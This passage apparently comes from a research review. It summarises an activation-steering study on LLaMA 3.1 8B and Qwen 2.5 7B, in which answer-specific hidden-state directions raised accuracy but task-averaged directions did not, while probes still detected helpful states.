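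Mehrafarin and Konstas found a different limit. For each question, they built a direction by averaging the hidden states that led to a right answer and subtracting half the average of those that did not. When the prompt asked only for the answer, rotating the model's state to point along this direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The steered models still wrote short intermediate steps when they had to compute the answer, but only about a tenth as much text as in their usual step-by-step reasoning. However, building the direction required knowing the right answer to that question. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% in LLaMA and 50% in Qwen, no better than without steering. They could still detect the helpful states across a whole task using probes, with an average AUC of 0.84 in LLaMA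 and 0.80 in Qwen.
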